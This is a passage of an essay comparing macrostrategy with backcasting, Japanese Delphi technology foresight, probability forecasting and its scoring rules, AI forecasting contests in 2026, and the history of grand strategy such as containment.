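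Like macrostrategy, backcasting treats the future as something to choose. But it requires an image of the desired future detailed enough to work back from. That is feasible for an energy system over the forty or fifty years that backcasters often consider, but not for the next million years. Bostrom's "OK outcome" includes every future without an existential catastrophe, so it provides no single image to start from.

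The target also usually stays fixed during the exercise. Kishita and colleagues mention several backcasting studies on "post-growth" and "degrowth", which start from societies that no longer pursue economic growth. So macrostrategists are not alone in considering whether to slow something down. But Bostrom left open whether economic growth is good or bad, whereas a degrowth study starts by assuming an answer.

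### Why many futurists don't try to predict

Futurists mainly aim to uncover images of different futures so that people can make informed decisions, according to the abstract of *The purposes of futures studies* (The Futurist, 1997), which states that "the primary goal of futurists is not to predict the future". Inayatullah describes a similar shift in the field over some fifty years, from predicting the future to mapping alternatives and then to shaping the futures that people want. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) presented backcasting as "a recipe for people who hate to predict".

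One reason is that there are no facts about the future to check a statement against. IRES's *Wendell Bell*, a short account of Bell's views, explains that statements about possible futures are not knowledge, so futurists offer a range of alternatives and planners can prepare for each. Another reason is that projections extend existing trends, which policies are often meant to change. A forecast of rising energy demand does little to help a government find out whether demand could fall. *Predictive value of horizon scanning for future scenarios* also raises the concern that the more people care whether their scenarios come true, the more they cling to past successes and the more shortsighted they become.

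Many futures practitioners have not rejected forecasting. Börjeson and colleagues counted forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, although they noted that the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. Mander and colleagues (2008), writing about British energy policy, observed that most scenarios still extend a few key drivers into the future.

Even so, much of the field had stopped aiming for point predictions well before Bostrom's 2014 talk, so avoiding them cannot by itself make macrostrategy distinct. If the view introduced earlier is right, the difference must come from the other half of that view, macrostrategy's concern with signs and priorities.

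### Choosing research to fund

Technology foresight has a more practical purpose, which is to choose research to support. The British researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin helped establish the term with their 1984 book *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners*. By foresight they meant ways of identifying areas of basic research that were starting to show strategic promise. Martin's broader, widely used definition from 1995 covers systematic attempts to look at the long-term future of science, technology, the economy and society, in order to find the research areas and emerging technologies likely to bring the largest economic and social benefits.

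Cuhls (2016) describes another function of foresight, communication among people with a stake in science and technology. An exercise may therefore be worthwhile even if its forecasts are poor, as long as researchers, companies and officials learn more about one another's plans.

Japan has run a large national foresight exercise about every five years since 1971. The next country to appear in a timeline by CIGS (2024), a Japanese think tank, is the United States, which drew up a list of critical technologies in 1991. New Zealand and Germany followed in 1992, South Korea in 1993, and Britain and France in 1994.

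### The Delphi method, round by round

The Japanese exercise has always included a survey that uses the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the United States. In a Delphi survey, the organisers ask experts the same questions at least twice and show them the group's answers in between. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of Japan's science ministry, now runs the surveys. NISTEP's *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) describes the latest one.

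Before the first round, eight panels with 96 specialists in total drew up 836 topics, each a short description of something that might exist by 2055. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024. Experts chose whichever topics they liked. For each one, they rated their own expertise, the topic's current importance to Japan, and Japan's standing relative to other advanced countries. They then estimated when it would become technically feasible somewhere in the world and when it would be in use in Japan, choosing from a list of mostly five-year periods or answering that it would never happen. They could also pick up to three areas for Japan to attend to, such as training, funding or regulation.

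NISTEP scheduled the second round for August and September. Only people who had answered in the first round could take part. They saw the combined results, answered the same questions again, and could change their answers.

Suppose five experts expect a technology to arrive in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2041 and 2060. The median, or middle answer, is 2035. After seeing the results, the most pessimistic expert moves from 2060 to 2045. The median is still 2035, but the range has shrunk from thirty years to fifteen. The experts agree more closely, although they may know no more than before.

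In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba measured how answers changed between rounds of a survey from the mid-2010s. The median date changed for about a fifth of the topics, usually moving two or three years later. The spread of answers narrowed for about half, to around five years. Some experts also drop out between rounds. According to NISTEP, 6,697 answered the first round of the 2019 survey and 5,352 answered the second.

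With this method, unlike in a meeting, nobody has to defer to a senior colleague, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. The drawback is that a median hides the views of the minority, who may be the only ones to see a breakthrough coming. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, gives an example. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to be able to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when the world heard about Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell.

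### How many of Japan's forecasts came true

Yokoo reports that twelve expert panels set up for the ninth survey judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys (1971 to 1992) to have been wholly or partly realised. A topic counted as partly realised if some of its contents had come about, or if it had come about from some points of view but not others. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised.

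The 70% therefore does not measure accurate timing, because a technology expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 would still count as a success. The *partly realised* category is also very generous. By the end of 2009, the panels had used it for a topic from 1992 on AI that imitates the brain's thought process, and for another on human efforts to balance the Earth's heat budget.

The results look less impressive when the categories are separated. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the status of each survey's topics about twenty years later.

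| Survey | Assessed in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The topics changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% does not show that the experts got worse at forecasting. Later surveys had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which is hard to judge and is often assessed as "partly realised". They also had fewer easy topics. The share that experts expected relatively soon fell from 24% in the first survey to under 2% in the fifth.

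The choice of topics to assess also affects the results. According to NISTEP, the first check of the 1971 survey covered 530 of the 644 topics and found 64% wholly or partly realised. The assessors included the topics that experts had expected before 1991, but apparently included later ones only if they had already come true. This raises the percentage, because the later topics could add successes but not failures.

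The Institute for Future Engineering carried out a newer check for NISTEP, the *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). It covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, with some left over from the fifth. The assessors first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles. They sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and experienced specialists then settled those that were still unresolved. Again, about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realised.

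These checks suggest that Japanese experts have been fairly good at listing things that would later exist in some form, which is much of what a ministry needs to decide which research to fund. The survey may also have helped bring about some of the successes, since a topic that ranks highly may attract money. That is not a problem for someone choosing research, but it makes the 70% a poor measure of how well the experts could foresee developments they had no influence over.

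### Technologies to promote and technologies to slow

NISTEP published the final report of the twelfth survey on 6 March 2026. *Coexistence through Blending and Crossing Boundaries* (Koiwai, 2026), a journalist's account named after the report's vision of society in 2050, describes the survey's four parts. Horizon scanning looked for early signs of change, and "visioning" gathered the futures that young people and other citizens wanted. The Delphi survey drew on more than 4,700 experts, and a scenario study described Japan's future society and ways of reaching it. *The 12th Foresight Survey's Scenario Study* (Okamura et al., 2025) labels the scanning part "futures that could happen" and the visioning part "futures we want", a division close to Amara's.

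The experts rated recycling more of the resources used in making batteries as most important, at 1.95 on an index with a maximum of 2. The next four were managing urban floods (1.89), warning of river embankments about to fail (1.87), keeping intruders out of critical infrastructure and connected devices (1.85), and predicting weather and disaster risks in finer detail (1.81). All five seem worth having, and four would help protect against disasters or intruders. A macrostrategist would have little reason to object to any of them.

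The difference is that the experts had no answer to choose if they thought Japan, or the world, would be better off without a technology. NISTEP's stated aim for the Delphi survey is to study science and technology that will matter to Japan over about thirty years and that "should be promoted from now". Experts rate importance from very high to very low, and very low would cover both a harmless gadget and a dangerous weapon that the expert hoped nobody would build. An expert could explain the distinction only in the comment box, which holds 250 characters. The available answers include stricter regulation, but it is listed among the things Japan should deal with to bring the technology about.

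Foresight of this kind can therefore set priorities among technologies that the organisers have mostly assumed are beneficial. Macrostrategists also ask which technologies to slow, the less popular half of differential technological development, and they consider the interests of humanity as a whole. A technology can be good for one country but bad for the world. Faster chips might help Japan against its competitors even if everyone would be safer with slower ones.

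This contrast has exceptions. NISTEP's definition of importance to Japan includes solving global problems. The 2026 report also proposes not fully automating some AI and robots, to leave people room for creativity. *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) reports that the twelfth survey included measures for dealing with a "singularity" in which AI surpasses humans. That topic scored 78 for importance, just below the paper's threshold of 80 for highlighting a topic. But the measures are one more thing to develop, so the experts could call for them without considering whether the AI itself should arrive later.

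### Where the fields meet

People and journals cross between these fields fairly often. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) praised Bostrom's book for showing the potential of serious thinking about the long-term future. He stressed that highly intelligent AI might be decades away or more, but that keeping it safe would be hard enough to justify serious research immediately. Setting this priority requires only a very rough prediction.

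Brundage found differential technological development "hard to disagree with", but he thought the book gave little insight into which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do it. He cited research on responsible innovation, a field that tries to bring social values into technology development, as evidence that such intervention is complex. His criticism about how to do it is fair, but his criticism about which technologies to target is too strong, since the same chapter argues at length that faster hardware progress looks undesirable on the impersonal standard.

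In 2019, Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, including Sandberg, published a paper in *Foresight* on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation. They described four kinds of path, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, undergoes a radical technological transformation, or spreads into space. They concluded that the first was unlikely to last into the distant future, much as Bostrom had argued in support of his rule of thumb. The paper resembles an explorative scenario study with a far longer horizon than usual, but they also considered whether present actions could change the path, and noted that whether to take those actions depends partly on ethics.

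FHI also produced something very close to technology foresight. Sandberg recalls that a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation led to a roadmap the next year, and that many of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023 to review progress. The roadmap, by Sandberg and Bostrom, divided the problem into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model, and it estimated how much computing power different levels of detail would require. An engineer could use it to decide what to work on next, whether or not emulation should be pursued. Bostrom later guessed that faster progress towards emulation would be bad.

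### What the experts can say about computer hardware

The Japanese surveys have covered hardware for decades, with mixed results. In 1992, experts expected synchrotron radiation to be in practical use by 2004 for etching chip features smaller than 10 nanometres. This was still not in practical use by 2009, mainly because of cost. They also expected mass storage that could write more than a gigabyte per second by 2004, but technical difficulties prevented it. An earlier panel had expected optical memory cards to be widely used by 1997, but other technologies took their place.

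The panels' attention to AI has varied much more. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched all the surveys for topics that used the term "AI" or its Japanese equivalent, and found 14 in 1992, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. They connect the rise and fall with successive booms in AI. The search would miss topics that described AI in other words, but the results suggest that the lists partly follow what specialists are already excited about. Bostrom, by contrast, began a book on existential risk in 2009 and, as Sandberg recalls, soon found the chapter on AI growing too large.

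In the twelfth survey, an AI system that uses quantum machine learning and consumes far less power scored 81 for importance. In 2019, a low-power AI chip with circuits stacked in three dimensions had scored 76. A country that imports most of its energy has an obvious reason to want efficient chips. Such chips would also make large amounts of computing cheaper, which was Bostrom's reason for worrying about hardware. A high importance score is consistent with their overall effect being either good or bad.

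Chip makers' own planning had the same gap. From the late 1990s until 2016, the industry published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which covered about the next fifteen years. It listed the specifications chips would have to meet each year to keep progress at its usual pace, and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to manufacture. This was a kind of backcasting, with the usual pace as the target. The roadmap showed companies and researchers which problems to solve first, but gave them no reason to prefer that pace to a slower one.

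Both kinds of work can still help with the judgment they leave out. Estimates of when computing power and AI methods will reach certain levels bear directly on the argument about hardware overhang. NISTEP could also keep its two survey rounds and add a question about whether the world would be better off if a technology came sooner or later. It would need to choose respondents carefully, because the people who rate their expertise as high in the current survey typically already work on the technology, and many of them would be being asked whether to slow their own research.

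## Forecasting: probabilities that can be scored

NISTEP's panels could call a topic "partly realised". Forecasters try to avoid such verdicts by wording each question so that everyone will later agree on the answer. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, call this the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means.

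In one tournament, for example, forecasters had to judge whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The question had a deadline and a yes-or-no answer. A forecaster might begin with how often such incidents occur. If deadly ones had occurred in four of the previous ten years (an invented figure), she would start at about 40%. She might raise her estimate to 80% if two navies then sent ships to the same reef, and would lower it again if they withdrew. At the end of the year, the organisers checked what had happened and scored everyone.

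### How scoring works

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The original version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these numbers. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because bad forecasters are sometimes lucky, so organisers average scores over many questions.

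Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it worsens to 0.25, and at 100% it is 0.30. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

Forecasters also want to be calibrated, meaning that events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Her average Brier score is 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest is more helpful and scores better, at about 0.085. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes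 Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The Brier score works poorly for very rare events. Suppose two people give a disaster chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.99998, almost the same, although one thought the disaster 100 times more likely than the other. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore preferred a logarithmic score in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), published by FHI. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The two people would score −6.9 and −11.5, where closer to zero is better. Anyone who had called the disaster impossible would score minus infinity, which no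 later forecasts could offset.

Some scholars want to penalise forecasters more for underestimating an existential risk than for overestimating it, because underestimating is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues rejected this. They wanted forecasters to report what they believe, and policymakers to consider afterwards how bad each mistake would be. Forecasters therefore begin by setting aside the standard of value that Bostrom's procedure starts from.

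### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected expert forecasts for almost twenty years and published the results in 2005. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary with the same title as his book, he asked participants to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts made some 28,000 predictions. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple algorithms that predicted more of the same. Tetlock also found that "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many.

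Tetlock thinks reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors agree that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, but reject the claim that the specialists did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The main study couldn't show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because its questions covered one, three or five years.

His next project was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran the tournament that included the South China Sea question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes five teams and a control group answering hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won. People with the best records in such contests became known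 as superforecasters. But they had shown their skill at forecasting months ahead, mostly on questions where a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Macrostrategists often need to estimate much smaller probabilities over much longer periods.

### Forecasts over decades

Old long-range forecasts are hard to score. One example in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast looks quite accurate, but it can't be given a Brier score because it didn't include a probability or a margin of error.

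Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions as a sideline. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, as shown by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on borders, where expertise had not helped in the short run.

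This is modest evidence that some people can forecast events 25 years ahead. The samples were small, the forecasters were in a hurry, and the authors call it surprising that they found anything worth publishing. They also tested how much the result depended on how history turned out. The specialists' advantage grew when the authors counted Iran as having acquired the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they supposed that a nuclear war had taken place.

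The same paper shows how small yearly risks accumulate. If an event has probability f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. It is a mistake to average the yearly figures, which gives 1%, or to add them, which gives 100%. A yearly existential risk of 0.1% would come to about 9.5% over the same period.

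The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 dealt with such risks directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they forecast and debated in four stages over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made others more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

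Checking both groups' short-term forecasts might help show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
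| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

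Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, although the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably better than a typical individual's. People's accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risk. So asking whoever scored best on the short-term questions would not give a reliable figure for the yearly existential risk from everything other than AI, which Bostrom's formula about delaying AI requires. A relationship may still appear as more answers come in. The next batch is due in 2030 and includes whether Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

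### AI forecasters in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best people, at least on short-term questions. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest the forecasting site Metaculus holds each season, people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring and an AI came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted AI systems in five of the top ten places in the summer contest as of 20 August. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best people. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported in October that no AI had won before.

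With only fifty questions, luck could strongly affect the result. Metaculus also runs a larger comparison, FutureEval, whose spring round had 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means equally good, was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

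The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from a different test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagreed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it correctly pointed out that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Nobody yet knows how well AI systems forecast 25 years ahead.

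AI has been unusually hard to forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

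AI forecasters share this weakness. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Todd explains his own errors by saying that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far.

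### Questions that help someone decide

In a March 2022 report, written a few months before the persuasion tournament, Karger and colleagues saw two obstacles to using forecasts to reduce existential risk. The outcomes come too late for forecasters to learn from them, and policymakers can't tell from a probability of disaster what to do about it.

They proposed to address the delay with "reciprocal scoring". Organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into two teams and ask each to predict the other's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question concerns engineered pandemics over the next 25 years. As long as the teams can't collude, and each expects the other to work hard, each team's best strategy should be to look for the true answer, since the other team will be doing the same.

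The method can't detect a mistake that both teams make. In 2022, for example, two teams of superforecasters might have predicted each other's low probabilities for the Mathematical Olympiad almost perfectly. The method would also miss a crucial consideration that nobody in either team had thought of. The authors admit that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, and they wanted to check the method against forecasts with real outcomes. They also hoped that people's success on early questions would help identify whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the first results of the persuasion tournament do not support this.

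They recommended conditional trees to make forecasts more useful for decisions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, and a tree links several of these forecasts, starting with events that will soon be settled. The report gives a good tree and a deliberately silly one, both with made-up probabilities. The last column here is calculated from the others. In the first row, it is (45% × 20%) + (55% × 8%) = 13.4%.

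| First event, by 2030 | Chance of world growth above 15% a year by 2045 | Risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 with that growth | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does well on a programming test | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI does not | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The Red Sox win the 2030 World Series | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |
| The Red Sox do not | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |

The programming test is worth watching because its result should change people's estimates a great deal, while the baseball result should not change them at all. The "evidence ratio" measures this difference by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. If that disagreement had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the programming question would have a ratio of 12 / 3 = 4, and the baseball question would have a ratio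 of zero. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later tried the method on the debate about AI risk by asking experts to construct such trees.

A policy can also be a branch. The report defines a policy's "absolute risk mitigation" as the probability of a disaster without the policy minus its probability with it. A positive number means the policy lowers the risk, so for existential risks, checking whether the number is positive or negative is very close to judging whether the policy is good or bad under maxipok. The size of the number also helps set priorities. In one of the report's examples, a $1 million policy reduces a risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and a $1 billion policy by 5%. The first reduces risk the most per dollar, but someone who can spend up to $100 million on a single policy should choose the second.

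Such numbers are easy to misread because a conditional forecast need not describe cause and effect. Alexander asks, for example, whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues. Similarly, if chip progress slows sharply before 2035, the reason may be a war between major powers, which would itself make a catastrophe more likely. A forecaster could therefore correctly associate slower chip progress with more danger, even if slowing it on purpose would make the world safer.

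Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. But nobody can score such a forecast, because no one will observe that imaginary world. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

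### What a date can and can't tell a decision-maker

Suppose forecasters with a perfect record gave an even chance of extremely powerful AI by 2038. Someone who holds the person-affecting standard might want to bring the date forward, and someone who holds the impersonal standard might want to push it back, even if both accept the forecast. The forecast also accounts for what the forecasters expect people to do to hurry or slow AI, so it doesn't measure how much difference another campaign or subsidy would make.

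People who ignore dates can still waste their effort. In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026 and published by Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. For example, he said there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American systems if such AI is two years away, but doing so could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

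A median of 2038 implies at least an even chance that a ten-year project started in 2026 will finish in time. Someone certain that AI would arrive in 2028 would abandon the project, and someone certain of 2050 might neglect emergency measures. Ord couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, so he wanted different people to prepare for different dates. Todd's findings are a reason to take early dates more seriously than forecasters usually have, although taking over the world would require far more than doing well on benchmarks.

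A projection of AI computing power can be useful in a similar way. If the computing power used to train the largest AI systems quadruples every year, it will grow 256-fold in four years. An electricity company could use this projection to plan power stations, and safety researchers could use it to estimate how large their experiments will need to be. A regulator whose rules apply above a fixed amount of computing power could estimate how soon the rules would cover many more companies. Extending the trend might be a reasonable start, given how well that worked in the persuasion tournament.

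The projection would be less informative about what the AI could do. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: initial training, reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets AI work as an agent. Agent software depends heavily on programming as well as on chips. Someone worried about a hardware overhang would also need to know when better methods will arrive.

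Forecasters could also compare policies. They might expect 256-fold growth under present rules, but only 64-fold growth if governments restricted chip sales. That forecast would give an official who wants slower progress a reason to support the restrictions and one who wants faster progress a reason to oppose them. To settle their disagreement, the officials would also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe under each policy and agree on whose welfare counts.

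## Grand strategy: whose ends, and against whom

Officials deciding whose welfare counts usually put their own country first. Most writers on grand strategy take this for granted and also expect some other country to get in the way.

### From winning wars to "large ends"

Milevski (2012), in *The Mythology of Grand Strategy*, traces the term "grand strategy" back to at least 1834, although people often credit the British soldier and journalist Basil Liddell Hart with inventing it. Milevski suspects that Liddell Hart took the idea from J.F.C. Fuller, an older British theorist who used the term in a 1917 report on tanks without defining it.

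Liddell Hart's first version of grand strategy, from 1925, was about finding an enemy nation's most vulnerable spot. By 1929 he had broadened it to mean directing all of a nation's resources towards the political object of a war, while looking beyond the war to the peace. A government that flattens an enemy's industry to win sooner, for example, may then have a ruined and resentful neighbour. He reprinted the 1929 account almost unchanged for nearly forty years, still describing the subject as unexplored.

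Other writers put more emphasis on peacetime. Fuller joked in 1923 that the grand strategist rests during war, because he does his work in peacetime. In 1942 Edward Mead Earle described the highest kind of strategy as combining a nation's policies and armaments so that the nation either avoids war or enters it with the best chance of winning.

The Yale historian John Lewis Gaddis dropped the reference to war. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Defining and Teaching Grand Strategy* (2011), he taught it as "the calculated relationship of means to large ends", which could also apply to a business or a charity. Law & Liberty's *Teaching Grand Strategy with Great Books* gives his later definition as the alignment of "potentially unlimited aspirations with necessarily limited capabilities". People whose ends exceed their means will eventually have to scale back their ends. Thomas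 Meaney and Stephen Wertheim complained in The Nation that Yale's course made a grand strategy out of everything, including the environment and culture.

Macrostrategy easily meets Gaddis's definition, since few aspirations are larger than a good future for everyone who will ever live, but it doesn't meet Liddell Hart's, which requires a war.

### Plans, principles and patterns

Silove (2017), in *Beyond the Buzzword*, found that scholars use the term "grand strategy" for three things. For an island state that depends on trade through a narrow strait, it could be a detailed plan for the navy, alliances and ports the state will need over the next twenty years. It could be a principle that ministers keep in mind, such as never letting one power control both shores. Or it could be a pattern of behaviour that a historian might notice, such as a century of siding with the weaker of two neighbours,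 whatever the ministers said they were doing.

All three are long-term, concern the state's highest priorities, and involve its military, diplomatic and economic means. According to *Article Review 93*, Roland's (2018) review of Silove's paper, Silove also expects a grand strategy to be coherent and to balance ends and means, but allows that one without these qualities may simply be a bad grand strategy.

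If any lasting pattern counts, hardly any state lacks a grand strategy. Bennett (2025), in *New writings on grand strategy*, discusses a book by Christopher Fettweis, who claims that every country has one, whether it knows it or not. That may be useful to a historian, but it gives a government no help in choosing what to do. A government that wants a plan has to do roughly the following:

1. Name the ends.
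2. Assess the rivals, including what they want and how they are likely to respond.
3. Match means to ends, and give up some ends if the means fall short.
4. Revise the plan as rivals respond.

The grand strategy literature gives the least help with the first step, deciding on the political object. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article points out that Liddell Hart's definition provides no tools for this decision, and that it is even harder without an identifiable threat. Bostrom's procedure, by contrast, starts by choosing a standard of value, and much of his disagreement with others is about that choice.

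### Containment

The usual example of a successful grand strategy is containment, the American policy of stopping the Soviet Union from extending its power. George Kennan, an American diplomat, set out the thinking behind it in the "Long Telegram" he sent from Moscow in 1946 and in an article he signed "X" the following year.

Kennan's goal was to hold the Soviet Union back, without another world war, until its system broke up or mellowed. He judged that its leaders were hostile but patient, and would usually retreat when they met firm resistance. That assessment affected the choice of means. If the main danger was that poor and demoralised countries would turn to communism, economic aid could do much to prevent it. In 1948 the United States began paying for Western Europe's recovery through the Marshall Plan.

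In 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and communists won the civil war in China. The next year NSC 68, a paper by President Truman's officials, called for a large military build-up. After North Korea invaded the South, American defence spending roughly tripled. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, worried that the country couldn't afford this indefinitely. In the Solarium exercise, he had three teams each argue for a different strategy. His administration kept the goal of containment but relied more on nuclear weapons, which cost less than large armies.

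Scholars disagree about whether containment was one strategy or several. Milevski stresses that the West had the same purpose for nearly fifty years and argues that containment always had one specific end, the internal collapse of the Soviet Union. Roland, following Silove, suggests treating containment as a principle and NSC 68 as one plan for applying it. Roland's approach fits the history better. Kennan objected to the military emphasis of NSC 68, and Gaddis gave his 1982 history of the period a plural title, *Strategies of Containment*. The end was also less specific than Milevski suggests, because Kennan would have been satisfied with a milder Soviet Union.

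Even the principle's influence may be overstated. Silove warns that it is hard to isolate a principle as the cause of what a state did. The United States might have helped Western Europe even without the principle, to have trading partners. President Bill Clinton thought that strategic coherence was "largely imposed after the fact", according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Evolution of Modern Grand Strategic Thought*.

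This makes success hard to measure. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without containment to see whether it would have collapsed anyway. Bennett reports the complaint that grand strategy scholars, though keen to be relevant to policymakers, often have nothing to tell them about what makes a grand strategy effective. Macrostrategists have the same difficulty, and they must wait much longer to see how most of their conclusions turn out.

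### Is macrostrategy a strategy?

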